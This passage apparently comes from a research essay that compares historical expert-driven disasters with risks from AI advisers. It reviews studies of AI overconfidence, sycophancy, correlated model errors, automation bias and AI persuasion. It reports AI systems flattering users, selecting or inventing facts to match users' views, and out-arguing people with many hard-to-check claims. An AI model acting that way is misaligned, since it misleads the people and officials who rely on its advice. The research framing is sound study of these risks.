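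A more accurate adviser might have saved a bank that wanted to know its risks. Goldman Sachs estimated the risk of mortgage CDOs from market prices instead of past defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may partly explain why it bet against such mortgages in time, though they could not interview the people involved. At other banks, an AI system that recommended a better model would have met the same objections as human modellers did. Its advice would have cut that year's bonuses, confused the auditors and perhaps lost the bank money until bankers elsewhere revised their views.

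After the crisis, banks kept using the Gaussian copula formula for CDOs, adjusted to allow for larger losses in recessions. Varma's *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well* cites a 2011 paper by international bank regulators on how banks estimate losses from events such as fraud and computer failures. Of the banks that used copulas for this, 83 per cent used the Gaussian one. Banks that relied on the same few AI models could likewise make correlated errors, and each might have good reasons not to be the first to stop.

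## What the disasters have in common, and whether they are a fair sample

A bank modeller who rejected the Gaussian copula risked a smaller bonus, while Peng Dehuai lost his post for criticising the Great Leap. Both penalties discouraged people from challenging a mistaken belief, but the five cases differ widely in how many people had to go along with the decision and how soon anyone could see the harm. The table uses the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts as its medical case and mortgage securities as its financial one, because they probably did more damage than the heart drugs or the collapse of LTCM.

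| | Great Leap | One-child policy | Chernobyl | Front sleeping | Mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Collective farms would produce a huge surplus | Only a one-child limit could prevent runaway growth | An emergency shutdown always slows the reaction | Babies are safer on their fronts | Top-rated securities would almost never default |
| Who doubted it | Peng Dehuai, some biologists | Liang Zhongtang | Physicists at Ignalina and the Kurchatov Institute | Abramson in 1944, a few researchers by 1970 | Some modellers and rating analysts |
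| Why the doubt failed | Mao punished it | Leaders preferred Song's projections | Designers thought the danger remote, and nobody told the operators | Nobody combined the evidence | Bonuses and accounting favoured the usual models |
| Feedback delay | One harvest, but officials hid it | Months for coercion, decades for ageing | Years, then seconds | Decades | A few years |
| People bound by the decision | About 650 million | Most couples in a country of nearly a billion | Staff at every RBMK plant | None, but millions of parents followed it | None, but many banks and investors relied on it |
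| Ease of reversal | Easy to order, but it took until 1961 | Easy to repeal, but it took until 2015 | Easy before the explosion, impossible after | Easy | Hard once prices fell |
| Estimated harm | 16.5–45 million deaths | 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, some of them forced | 30 early deaths, perhaps 4,000–93,000 in the long run | Roughly 60,000 infant deaths | $115 billion lost by four firms |

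### Which features the disasters share

Six features come up repeatedly, but few of them are present every time.

| Feature | Great Leap | One-child policy | Chernobyl | Front sleeping | Mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model trusted outside its evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Prestige borrowed from another field | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dissent costly or unheard | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
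| Uniform application | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Late feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision hard to undo | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Experts usually had some grounds for trusting their models. Chinese harvests had grown while the government was collectivising farms, Soviet military reactors had run for years without an accident, and American house prices had risen for two decades. The experts then applied their models to conditions in which nobody had tested them. The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts fits this pattern less well, because doctors relied on a plausible story about choking rather than a calculation or a long record.

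Prestige earned in another field matters less in these disasters than Song Jian's case alone would suggest. It helped both Song and Qian Xuesen in China, but nuclear specialists designed the reactor, doctors wrote the advice on infant sleep, and financial specialists built the mortgage models. A rule against trusting experts outside their own field would have helped only in the Chinese cases.

Feedback did not come late in the Great Leap, the deadliest of the five disasters, because crops failed within a season. Both Chinese policies were also easy to reverse in principle, yet the one-child policy lasted 35 years. How easily a government could reverse a decision was a poor guide to how long the mistake lasted.

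In every case, somebody qualified had doubts. Liang is a partial exception to the pattern of unheard dissent, because officials did hear his objections. In medicine, nobody had to silence the doubters, because the evidence was scattered across separate studies. Scott's four conditions for a planning disaster fit the two Chinese policies well, but not the infant sleep or mortgage cases.

### What causes an error and what enlarges it

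Trusting a model too far causes errors, and borrowed prestige helps to get them adopted. Uniform application, late feedback and difficulty of reversal don't make a belief any less accurate, but they affect how much harm it does. For a harm that continues at a steady rate:

total harm = harm per person per year × people affected × years until it stops

Front sleeping caused an estimated 11,000 infant deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, or about 610 a year. If doctors had recommended it to only a tenth of families and stopped after three years, about 180 babies would have died, even if doctors had known no more about infant sleep at the start.

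Suppressing dissent can let a bad plan go through and then keep it running for longer. In the Great Leap, critics' silence after the plan began seems to have done more harm than their silence before it, because the historian Dong Fu dates more than half of the deaths to the winter and spring after Peng's fall.

The formula doesn't fit Chernobyl, where much of the harm came from one explosion. Every RBMK reactor had the faulty rods but only one exploded, so using the same design everywhere made an accident more likely without making this one larger.

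### One change that might have limited each disaster

In the summer of 1959, China's leaders could have checked the harvest independently and cut the grain quotas. That would probably have saved more lives than correcting any of the farming advice a year earlier. Liang's two-child plan would have spared many families the harshest pressure, although officials had also used coercion to enforce the looser limits of the 1970s. At Chernobyl, keeping the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core would probably have prevented the disaster.

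For infant sleep, the best candidate is a committee to combine the two available studies in 1970. For mortgages, it is rating agencies refusing to give top grades to securities made from the middle tranches of other securities. A limit on banks' borrowing is almost as good a candidate, and it would also have helped banks survive mistakes nobody had thought of.

Only the change to infant sleep advice depended mainly on combining information. In the other four cases, somebody already knew enough to be worried but couldn't make the people in charge act. A better adviser working alone might therefore have prevented the infant sleep disaster, but preventing the others would also have required people in charge who were willing to listen.

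### How hindsight makes disasters look predictable

These remedies seem obvious now, which is a reason to be wary of them. The classic demonstration of hindsight bias dates from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a 150-word account of a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They had to estimate, from the account alone, how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not know the result. For each of the other four groups, the account ended with a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened.

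| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate by those told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of those four groups had been told a false result, and they still judged it more likely. Across 24 such comparisons, using four events, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the result, and the average rise was still 9.2 points.

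Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after early defeats. Investigators who know a reactor exploded may pick out a warning letter in much the same way.

Each group in the main experiment had only about 20 students, and replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025. Hundreds of other papers have studied hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but the size of the effect in the original experiment may not be typical.

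Hindsight bias can make the planners' mistakes look obvious, which can lead people to assume that a cleverer adviser, such as an AI, would easily have avoided them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the original experiment, describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. One protection is to rely on what people said before they knew the outcome, such as the Kurchatov Institute's letter of 1983 or Peng's warning of famine. But respected people have also warned against programmes that succeeded.

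### Confident programmes that succeeded

In 1966 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its members to pay for a ten-year campaign to eradicate smallpox, which then infected 10 to 15 million people a year. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with the man who led the campaign, reports that campaigns against four other diseases had already failed and that the WHO's own director-general thought eradication was impossible. The plan passed with two votes to spare. The last natural outbreak was in October 1977, less than 11 years after the campaign began.

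The experts had been wrong about how smallpox spread. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) explains that a WHO committee called in 1964 for 100 per cent vaccination because it assumed the disease was highly contagious. Early in 1967 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced an epidemic before his main vaccine supply had arrived. He gave the few doses he could find to people who had been close to patients, and the epidemic soon ended. Smallpox later broke out in a nearby city where his team had successfully vaccinated 88 per cent of the population.

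Field workers learned that a smallpox patient rarely infected more than two other people, whereas a measles patient often infected six or more. They could therefore stop a smallpox outbreak by finding the patients and vaccinating the people around them. Eastern Nigeria did this in five months by vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people. The American-led programme adopted the new method throughout West Africa in autumn 1968, less than two years after the campaign began.

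The new campaign also measured its progress by counting cases. Before 1967, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, health officials had mainly counted vaccinations. Several countries reported with satisfaction that they vaccinated at least half their people every year, although smallpox remained common because the vaccine was poor and supervision was weak.

In India, reports of smallpox passed through a hierarchy of offices that delayed and sometimes altered them, much as Chinese officials had altered harvest figures. The campaign bypassed the hierarchy by sending 130,000 health workers to search villages. At first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. Lane adds that India paid a growing reward to anyone who reported a genuine case.

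Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. Patients had an obvious rash, no animal carried the disease, and the vaccine gave long protection. The campaign is also a success picked from a group that includes four earlier failures. One of these, the malaria campaign, cost more than $2.5 billion and drew some of the best staff away from ordinary health services. Henderson and Klepac describe waste and disruption from it but no mass death, so it is an example of confident experts failing without causing a catastrophe.

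The Green Revolution is a closer match for the Great Leap, because both relied on central experts who thought they could get much more grain from Asian fields. International research institutes bred new varieties of rice and wheat, which reached many countries from 1965. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) compares crops that had new varieties with crops that did not, and estimates that the new varieties raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that a ten-year delay would have left average income in those countries 17 per cent lower in 2010. Nobody can observe what a delay would have done, but even a much smaller effect would make the programme a success.

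The new wheat also spread fast. By 1970 farmers in four South Asian countries had planted nearly 10 million hectares of it. But breeders had been improving wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and the new plants had shorter, stiffer stalks that could hold up heavy heads of grain. Many farmers got the seed from other farmers, which gave them a chance to see how it grew, and national programmes adapted the varieties to local conditions. Some regions gained little at first because the early varieties did not suit their crops, but farmers there could generally keep growing their old ones.

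Both programmes had the confidence, central expertise and scale of the disasters, and the smallpox campaign also began with an important false belief. They differed from the disasters mainly in how quickly the plan could change in response to results, and in how freely people could adapt it. The WHO could only persuade national programmes, not command them, and no two of those programmes were exactly alike.

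Two famous successes can't prove that those differences were decisive. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 large expert plans, and ten end in disaster. They apply nine of those ten everywhere at once, and do the same with 495 of the other 990. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that 90 per cent of them involved uniform plans. Yet only 1.8 per cent of uniform plans end in disaster (9 of 504), compared with 0.2 per cent of the others (1 of 496). Uniform plans are about nine times as likely to end in disaster, but more than 98 per cent of them avoid it.

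To find the real figures, researchers would need a list of plans chosen without regard to how they turned out. Medicine comes close with the review that found 396 reversals. The review has its own biases, but it suggests that expert errors are common and that few are catastrophic.

### Is severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely?

Shah and colleagues base much of their confidence about AI mistakes on the claim that human mistakes almost never cause severe harm. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, so the Great Leap famine killed between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent of humanity. Even the highest estimate for Chernobyl comes to about one person in 50,000. None of the five cases came anywhere near causing extinction, but how many count as severe depends on where the bar is:

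| Minimum for severe harm | Cases that qualify |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | None |
| Death of 10% of humanity | None |
| Death of 1% of humanity | The Great Leap, on the higher estimates |
| 1 million deaths | The Great Leap |
| 10,000 deaths | The Great Leap, front sleeping and, on some estimates, Chernobyl |

If the Great Leap was the only sincere mistake in a century to kill at least a million people, the risk of such a mistake is about 1 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). A single event is very weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 18 years and one in 4,000 years. Still, it gives little support for calling such mistakes extremely unlikely.

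The answer also depends on whether politics counts as part of the mistake. If only the farming advice counts, the best-measured part is the sparrow campaign, which accounts for nearly two million deaths. The inflexible grain quotas, which an honest planner could also have set, account for between 5 and 19 million, though some of these deaths may also be included in the sparrow figure. We could also leave out everything after Peng's warning in July 1959, when the error no longer looked sincere. On Dong's dating, that removes more than half of the deaths but probably still leaves millions.

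An estimate of what a better adviser could have prevented should leave out the harm that leaders would have done anyway. But politics still matters for predicting what will happen when governments act on an AI system's honest mistakes, because it will influence those governments too.

The claim is much stronger if the bar is extinction, but the historical record offers little evidence about it, because nobody would be here to count a mistake that had killed everyone. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can't wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. Geography also limited the largest mistakes. Mao's orders reached a little over a fifth of humanity, and in 1961 China could still buy grain from countries that had not followed them. If an AI model used all over the world held a mistaken belief, its effects would cross borders, although most users could still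 ignore the model's advice.

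## Whether AI advisers make the planners' mistakes

A widely used AI model's mistaken beliefs will do more damage if it states them too confidently, or repeats them because users like hearing them. Researchers have tested AI systems for these faults and others the planners showed. Few of the tests included human experts, and several used models much weaker than today's best.

### Overconfidence on unsettled questions

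Planners have to judge questions that nobody has answered yet. Unsolved mathematical problems test whether an AI system can do this, because it can't look up the answer and experts can check its work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved shapes. The model had to choose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state its chance for each. It then worked on them from 12 August to 1 September 2026.

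After the researchers removed 13 problems that already had solutions or had faulty wording, 87 remained. The model's stated chances averaged 61.7 per cent, so it should have solved about 54. It solved nine:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The AI's forecasts had a squared-error score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50 per cent. The forecasts were still useful for choosing between problems. The AI solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance of success, compared with five of the other 70. It often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

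Part of the gap comes from letting the model choose the problems. Anyone who makes rough estimates and keeps only the most promising ones will keep many that are too high by luck, so the model would probably look less overconfident on problems someone else picked. But governments also choose plans partly because the forecasts look good, so they run the same risk. No mathematicians took the test, although the researchers remark that mathematicians often spend years on problems with no solution in sight.

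*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions and also tested a human volunteer. A quarter of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, where lower is better. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always claiming a 25 per cent chance of being right.

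On the unanswerable questions, the best models and the volunteer were slightly underconfident. One volunteer can't represent human experts, but the result suggests that good models recognise questions they can't answer. The conjectures were harder to judge because they looked solvable, just as most plans look workable to the people proposing them.

People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and are sometimes underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model to guess the age at which someone of a given sex who had reached a given age would die, and to estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. On average, the models put their chance of being within one year at 34.2 per cent, when it was 9.6 per cent,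 and their chance of being within 20 years at 80.5 per cent, when it was 92 per cent. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared GPT-4o with people from a 2008 experiment and found that the model's confidence varied less with difficulty than theirs did.

It is unclear whether more reasoning improves calibration. In the life-expectancy test, "reasoning" models gave their answers an average 53.5 per cent chance of being right, and were right 54.2 per cent of the time. For ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5 and 52.8 per cent. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models of the time on questions from prediction markets and found that extended reasoning made calibration worse. Stronger models have since replaced most of those in both studies.

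Researchers can correct some overconfidence after a model has answered. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate quantities by giving ranges that should contain the true answer 99 per cent of the time, but only 65 per cent of the ranges contained it. A statistical adjustment raised the share to 99 per cent, but such an adjustment relies on similar questions with known answers, which a government trying a new policy doesn't have.

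The best AI systems are probably better calibrated than most human experts about events a few months away, judging by forecasting contests. Nobody seems to have compared how well the two predict the outcome of a large plan.

### Telling leaders what they want to hear

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A system that learns from users' approval can learn to flatter them without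 anybody intending it, much as Chinese officials learned to report high growth when promotion depended on it.

The fault did not disappear with that update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, with no significant change among models released since 2024. Anthropic's own tests, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), look more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The results are compatible because Anthropic tested for excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and a model can avoid all three and still give a one-sided list of arguments.

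One-sided evidence can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Suppose vaccines are safe, but a user starts out with no idea whether they are. In each of 100 rounds she gives an opinion, and the more she believes vaccines are dangerous, the more likely she is to say so. The chatbot then finds two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to safety and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.

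The user assumes that the chatbot picks a fact at random. Each report of danger therefore multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each report of safety divides them by 1.5:

odds of danger = 1.5^(reports of danger − reports of safety)

The user becomes 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. If the chatbot really picks which fact to report at random, this happens to fewer than one user in 100. A sycophantic chatbot instead reports whichever of two facts supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents one if neither does. When every reply is sycophantic, half of users end up almost certain of the false belief.

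Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot that states only true facts can still support her if at least one of its two facts suggests that they are. That happens 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40 per cent for a fact picked at random. Most of the facts heard by a user who firmly believes the falsehood will therefore support it, even though they are all true.

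Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues repeated the simulation with a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often. Far fewer users were misled, but sycophancy still did some harm when it affected between 10 and 50 per cent of replies. When most replies were sycophantic, users could usually tell. Selectively chosen facts misled these users more than made-up claims did, probably because they are harder to detect.

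The imaginary user has no other source of information, but a minister can read a newspaper or visit a farm. Real people may also be harder to sway. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* included chatbots that its researchers had made more sycophantic than any ordinary model they tested, but these chatbots did not polarise participants' choices.

Chandra and colleagues compare sycophantic chatbots to the yes-men around powerful people. The forum post *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis* makes the same comparison and argues that leaders gradually keep the people who agree with them and lose sight of reality. One reader offered the Chinese famine as an example. Another objected that chief executives stay in touch with reality through profit and growth figures, and a third replied that dictators can have people stage a false reality for them. Chinese officials staged record harvests in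 this way.

Mao's frightened officials all repeated his view, whereas a sycophantic AI model that agrees with a minister will also tend to agree with the minister's critics. The model is therefore less likely to spread one error across a whole country, but it may leave everyone more certain of the errors they started with. No study has directly tested whether AI systems or human advisers flatter more when the same leader shows them the same bad plan. Giving the plan to a second model without revealing who favours it could reduce the flattery.

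### Acting too late on delayed effects

Dörner's volunteers often noticed a problem only after it had become hard to stop. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) tested whether an AI system would do the same. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, acted as mayor of a simulated city of a million people for a year. Each week it received the latest case numbers and its memory of a few earlier weeks, then decided how far to close businesses, from 0 to 100 per cent.

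At first, each infected person infects about two others. A closure of 62.5 per cent would cut that to about one, so any stricter closure would make the epidemic shrink from the start. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan counted infections over the year and measured how far the mayor's forecasts were from what happened, but they didn't set a passing score.

The AI mayor mostly waited for cases to rise before acting. It also chose weaker restrictions when the weeks it remembered had been worse, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damage by comparing it with earlier damage. Adding a paragraph on how epidemics grow and how restrictions slow them to its instructions cut the year's infections by about a third.

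In another version, the researchers averaged the decisions of ten copies of the model. Averaging raised infections by about a third when the copies were not given the paragraph and cut them by about half when they were. These figures come from a simulation in which people changed their behaviour only when the government made them. The differences were smaller when people also became cautious on their own. Averaging therefore helped only when the model had a good explanation of the problem, and in a real crisis the experts may give it a bad one.

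The test was somewhat unfair to the model. The researchers instructed it, as mayor, to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified closing it, which explains some of the delay. They also instructed it to protect the economy but did not score economic damage.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests foresight in groups of five AI agents. Each group shares a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round and can save any surplus. The fish left in the lake double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A group fails if the fishery collapses early or any agent runs out of both fish and savings.

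A small excess can empty the lake quickly. Suppose its capacity has fallen to 65 and the five agents go on catching the 35 fish they need:

| Round | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

They could have caught 32.5 fish a round indefinitely. To survive a decline like this, they must save fish while the lake is still rich and then live partly on their savings. Rehm ran eight models through three versions of the lake, with and without the power to propose laws and vote on them. Each percentage covers 40 runs:

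| Lake | Groups that survived without laws | Groups that survived with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish throughout | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declines, but early savings can cover the gap | 5% | 5% |
| Declines too far to feed all five | 0% | 2.5% |

In the middle version, 38 of 40 groups failed although everyone could have survived. Even with plenty of fish, nearly half of the groups without laws failed. With extended reasoning, survival in the harshest version rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, but the groups that survived always did so by voting members out, which did not count as failure. Rehm did not try extended reasoning in the middle version, where foresight matters most.

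The agents were also more willing to accept future sacrifices than immediate ones. Rehm showed them different versions of a law that would expel a member. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. The delayed version also named nobody, so the delay may not fully explain the difference.

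Most of Rehm's models were small, and the strongest current systems might do much better. The groups may have failed because they could not cooperate rather than because they did not look ahead. No people played either game, and although most of Dörner's students failed too, their task was too different to show whether AI systems handle delay better or worse than human planners.

### Errors that different models share

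If different companies' models made independent mistakes, a government could use one to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer both count as wrong. Current models may also differ from those in the study.

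A second AI model is a weaker check on the first than it seems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) warn on theoretical grounds that widely repeated AI errors could enter the text used to train later models and then grow.

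Human experts share errors too, as doctors did when they recommended that babies sleep on their fronts. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This suggests AI may be more prone to shared errors, but the experiment did not compare models with experts judging a plan.

### An experiment that would test the comparison directly

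Researchers could give AI advisers and human experts the same file of evidence from just before a historical decision, with the outcome left out. Each adviser would estimate the chance of serious harm, identify the weakest assumption, and recommend adopting the plan, testing it first or dropping it. The files would have to include successes such as the smallpox campaign, because otherwise an adviser who rejected every plan would get a perfect score. Half the advisers could read a note saying that the leader favoured the plan. If they estimated less danger than the others, the difference would measure sycophancy. Testing several models and several experts would show how often members of each group made the same mistake.

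The main difficulty is that the history is already in AI models' training data. A model asked in 2026 about sowing rice eight times as thickly as usual can draw on accounts of what happened in China. Telling it to ignore the outcome may not work, since Fischhoff's students could not do so when he asked them to. Changing the names would help little if the plan itself was distinctive. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1958, but with so much less text it would be a far weaker adviser than the ones governments consult now. Many human experts also know these cases.

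There are also too few famous disasters to compare experts with AI systems reliably. If experts caught 40 per cent of bad plans and AI systems caught 60 per cent, researchers would need roughly 100 bad plans to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Medicine could supply that many cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Doctors and AI systems could each predict which established treatments new trials will overturn, before the trials report their results. Reviews of medical journals found reversal rates of 13 to 24 per cent. At those rates, about 400 to 800 trials would produce 100 reversals, though the rate may be lower outside prominent journals.

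A trial could test whether advisers can spot a mistaken consensus, but most trials end too soon to test whether they can foresee harms that take decades to appear. To test that, experts and AI systems could govern the same simulated country, where 30 years pass in an afternoon. The designers could change the simulation's rules for each run so that neither side could rely on having seen the outcome before.

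## Whether people would catch an AI adviser's mistakes

A minister can refuse a bad plan from an AI system, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may make her less likely to do so. The bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but many recent experiments test doctors, whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

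### Doctors who followed wrong advice

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers controlled the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
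|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong, although they had the X-ray in front of them. The first column shows how radiologists did with a correct suggestion, so they might have done worse without one.

Other experiments have found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples and estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of each one. In 560 estimates with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times. Of those changes, 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the experts' estimates less accurate when such changes occurred.

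Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a real AI system on 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer 64 per cent of the time. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician resisted the AI's answer 65 per cent of the time, and so followed the wrong advice in about a third of these cases.

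The sources made a large difference:

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more tempting for other reasons. Still, the result is a bad sign for catching sincere errors, because advisers who make them usually have sources. An AI system advising parents in 1960 could have cited Spock and many other books to support putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

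One remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but Chanda's physicians decided first and still gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. Explanations help mainly when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. It is harder for an official to check what a farm policy will do in ten years than for a doctor to look at an X-ray again.

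### Doctors who ignored good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with an AI model and some without. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

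Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians did better on patient-care tasks with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either study.

Human review can lower average accuracy. Suppose an AI adviser answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly. A reviewer catches 65 per cent of its errors but also overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers. The reviewer removes 13 errors and adds 49, so if all errors are equally harmful, the advice would be better without the review.

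But a ministry that rejects a good sowing method loses some grain, while one that imposes a bad method everywhere may cause a famine. In the example, the reviewer is worth having if the errors they remove do, on average, about four times as much harm as the errors they add (49/13). This is a reason to concentrate human review on decisions that could do enormous harm, even if people would do better to follow the AI on most others.

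### When a persuasive adviser is wrong

In these experiments, the AI gave its answer and perhaps some sources, but did not argue with anyone who disagreed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems now argue more persuasively than trained people. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked people to rate how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the policy again.

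The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could research the topics in advance and win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with about 14 for the AI systems. Forty-three of the debaters then spent around eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they moved opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement that could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

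The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

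A minister therefore can't rely on her impression of an AI adviser's argument. Checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take her about three hours, and she might still miss the mistake, because a bad plan can be supported entirely by true claims. Sparrows did eat China's grain, but the farmers who complained to Mao didn't mention that sparrows also ate insects that damaged crops.

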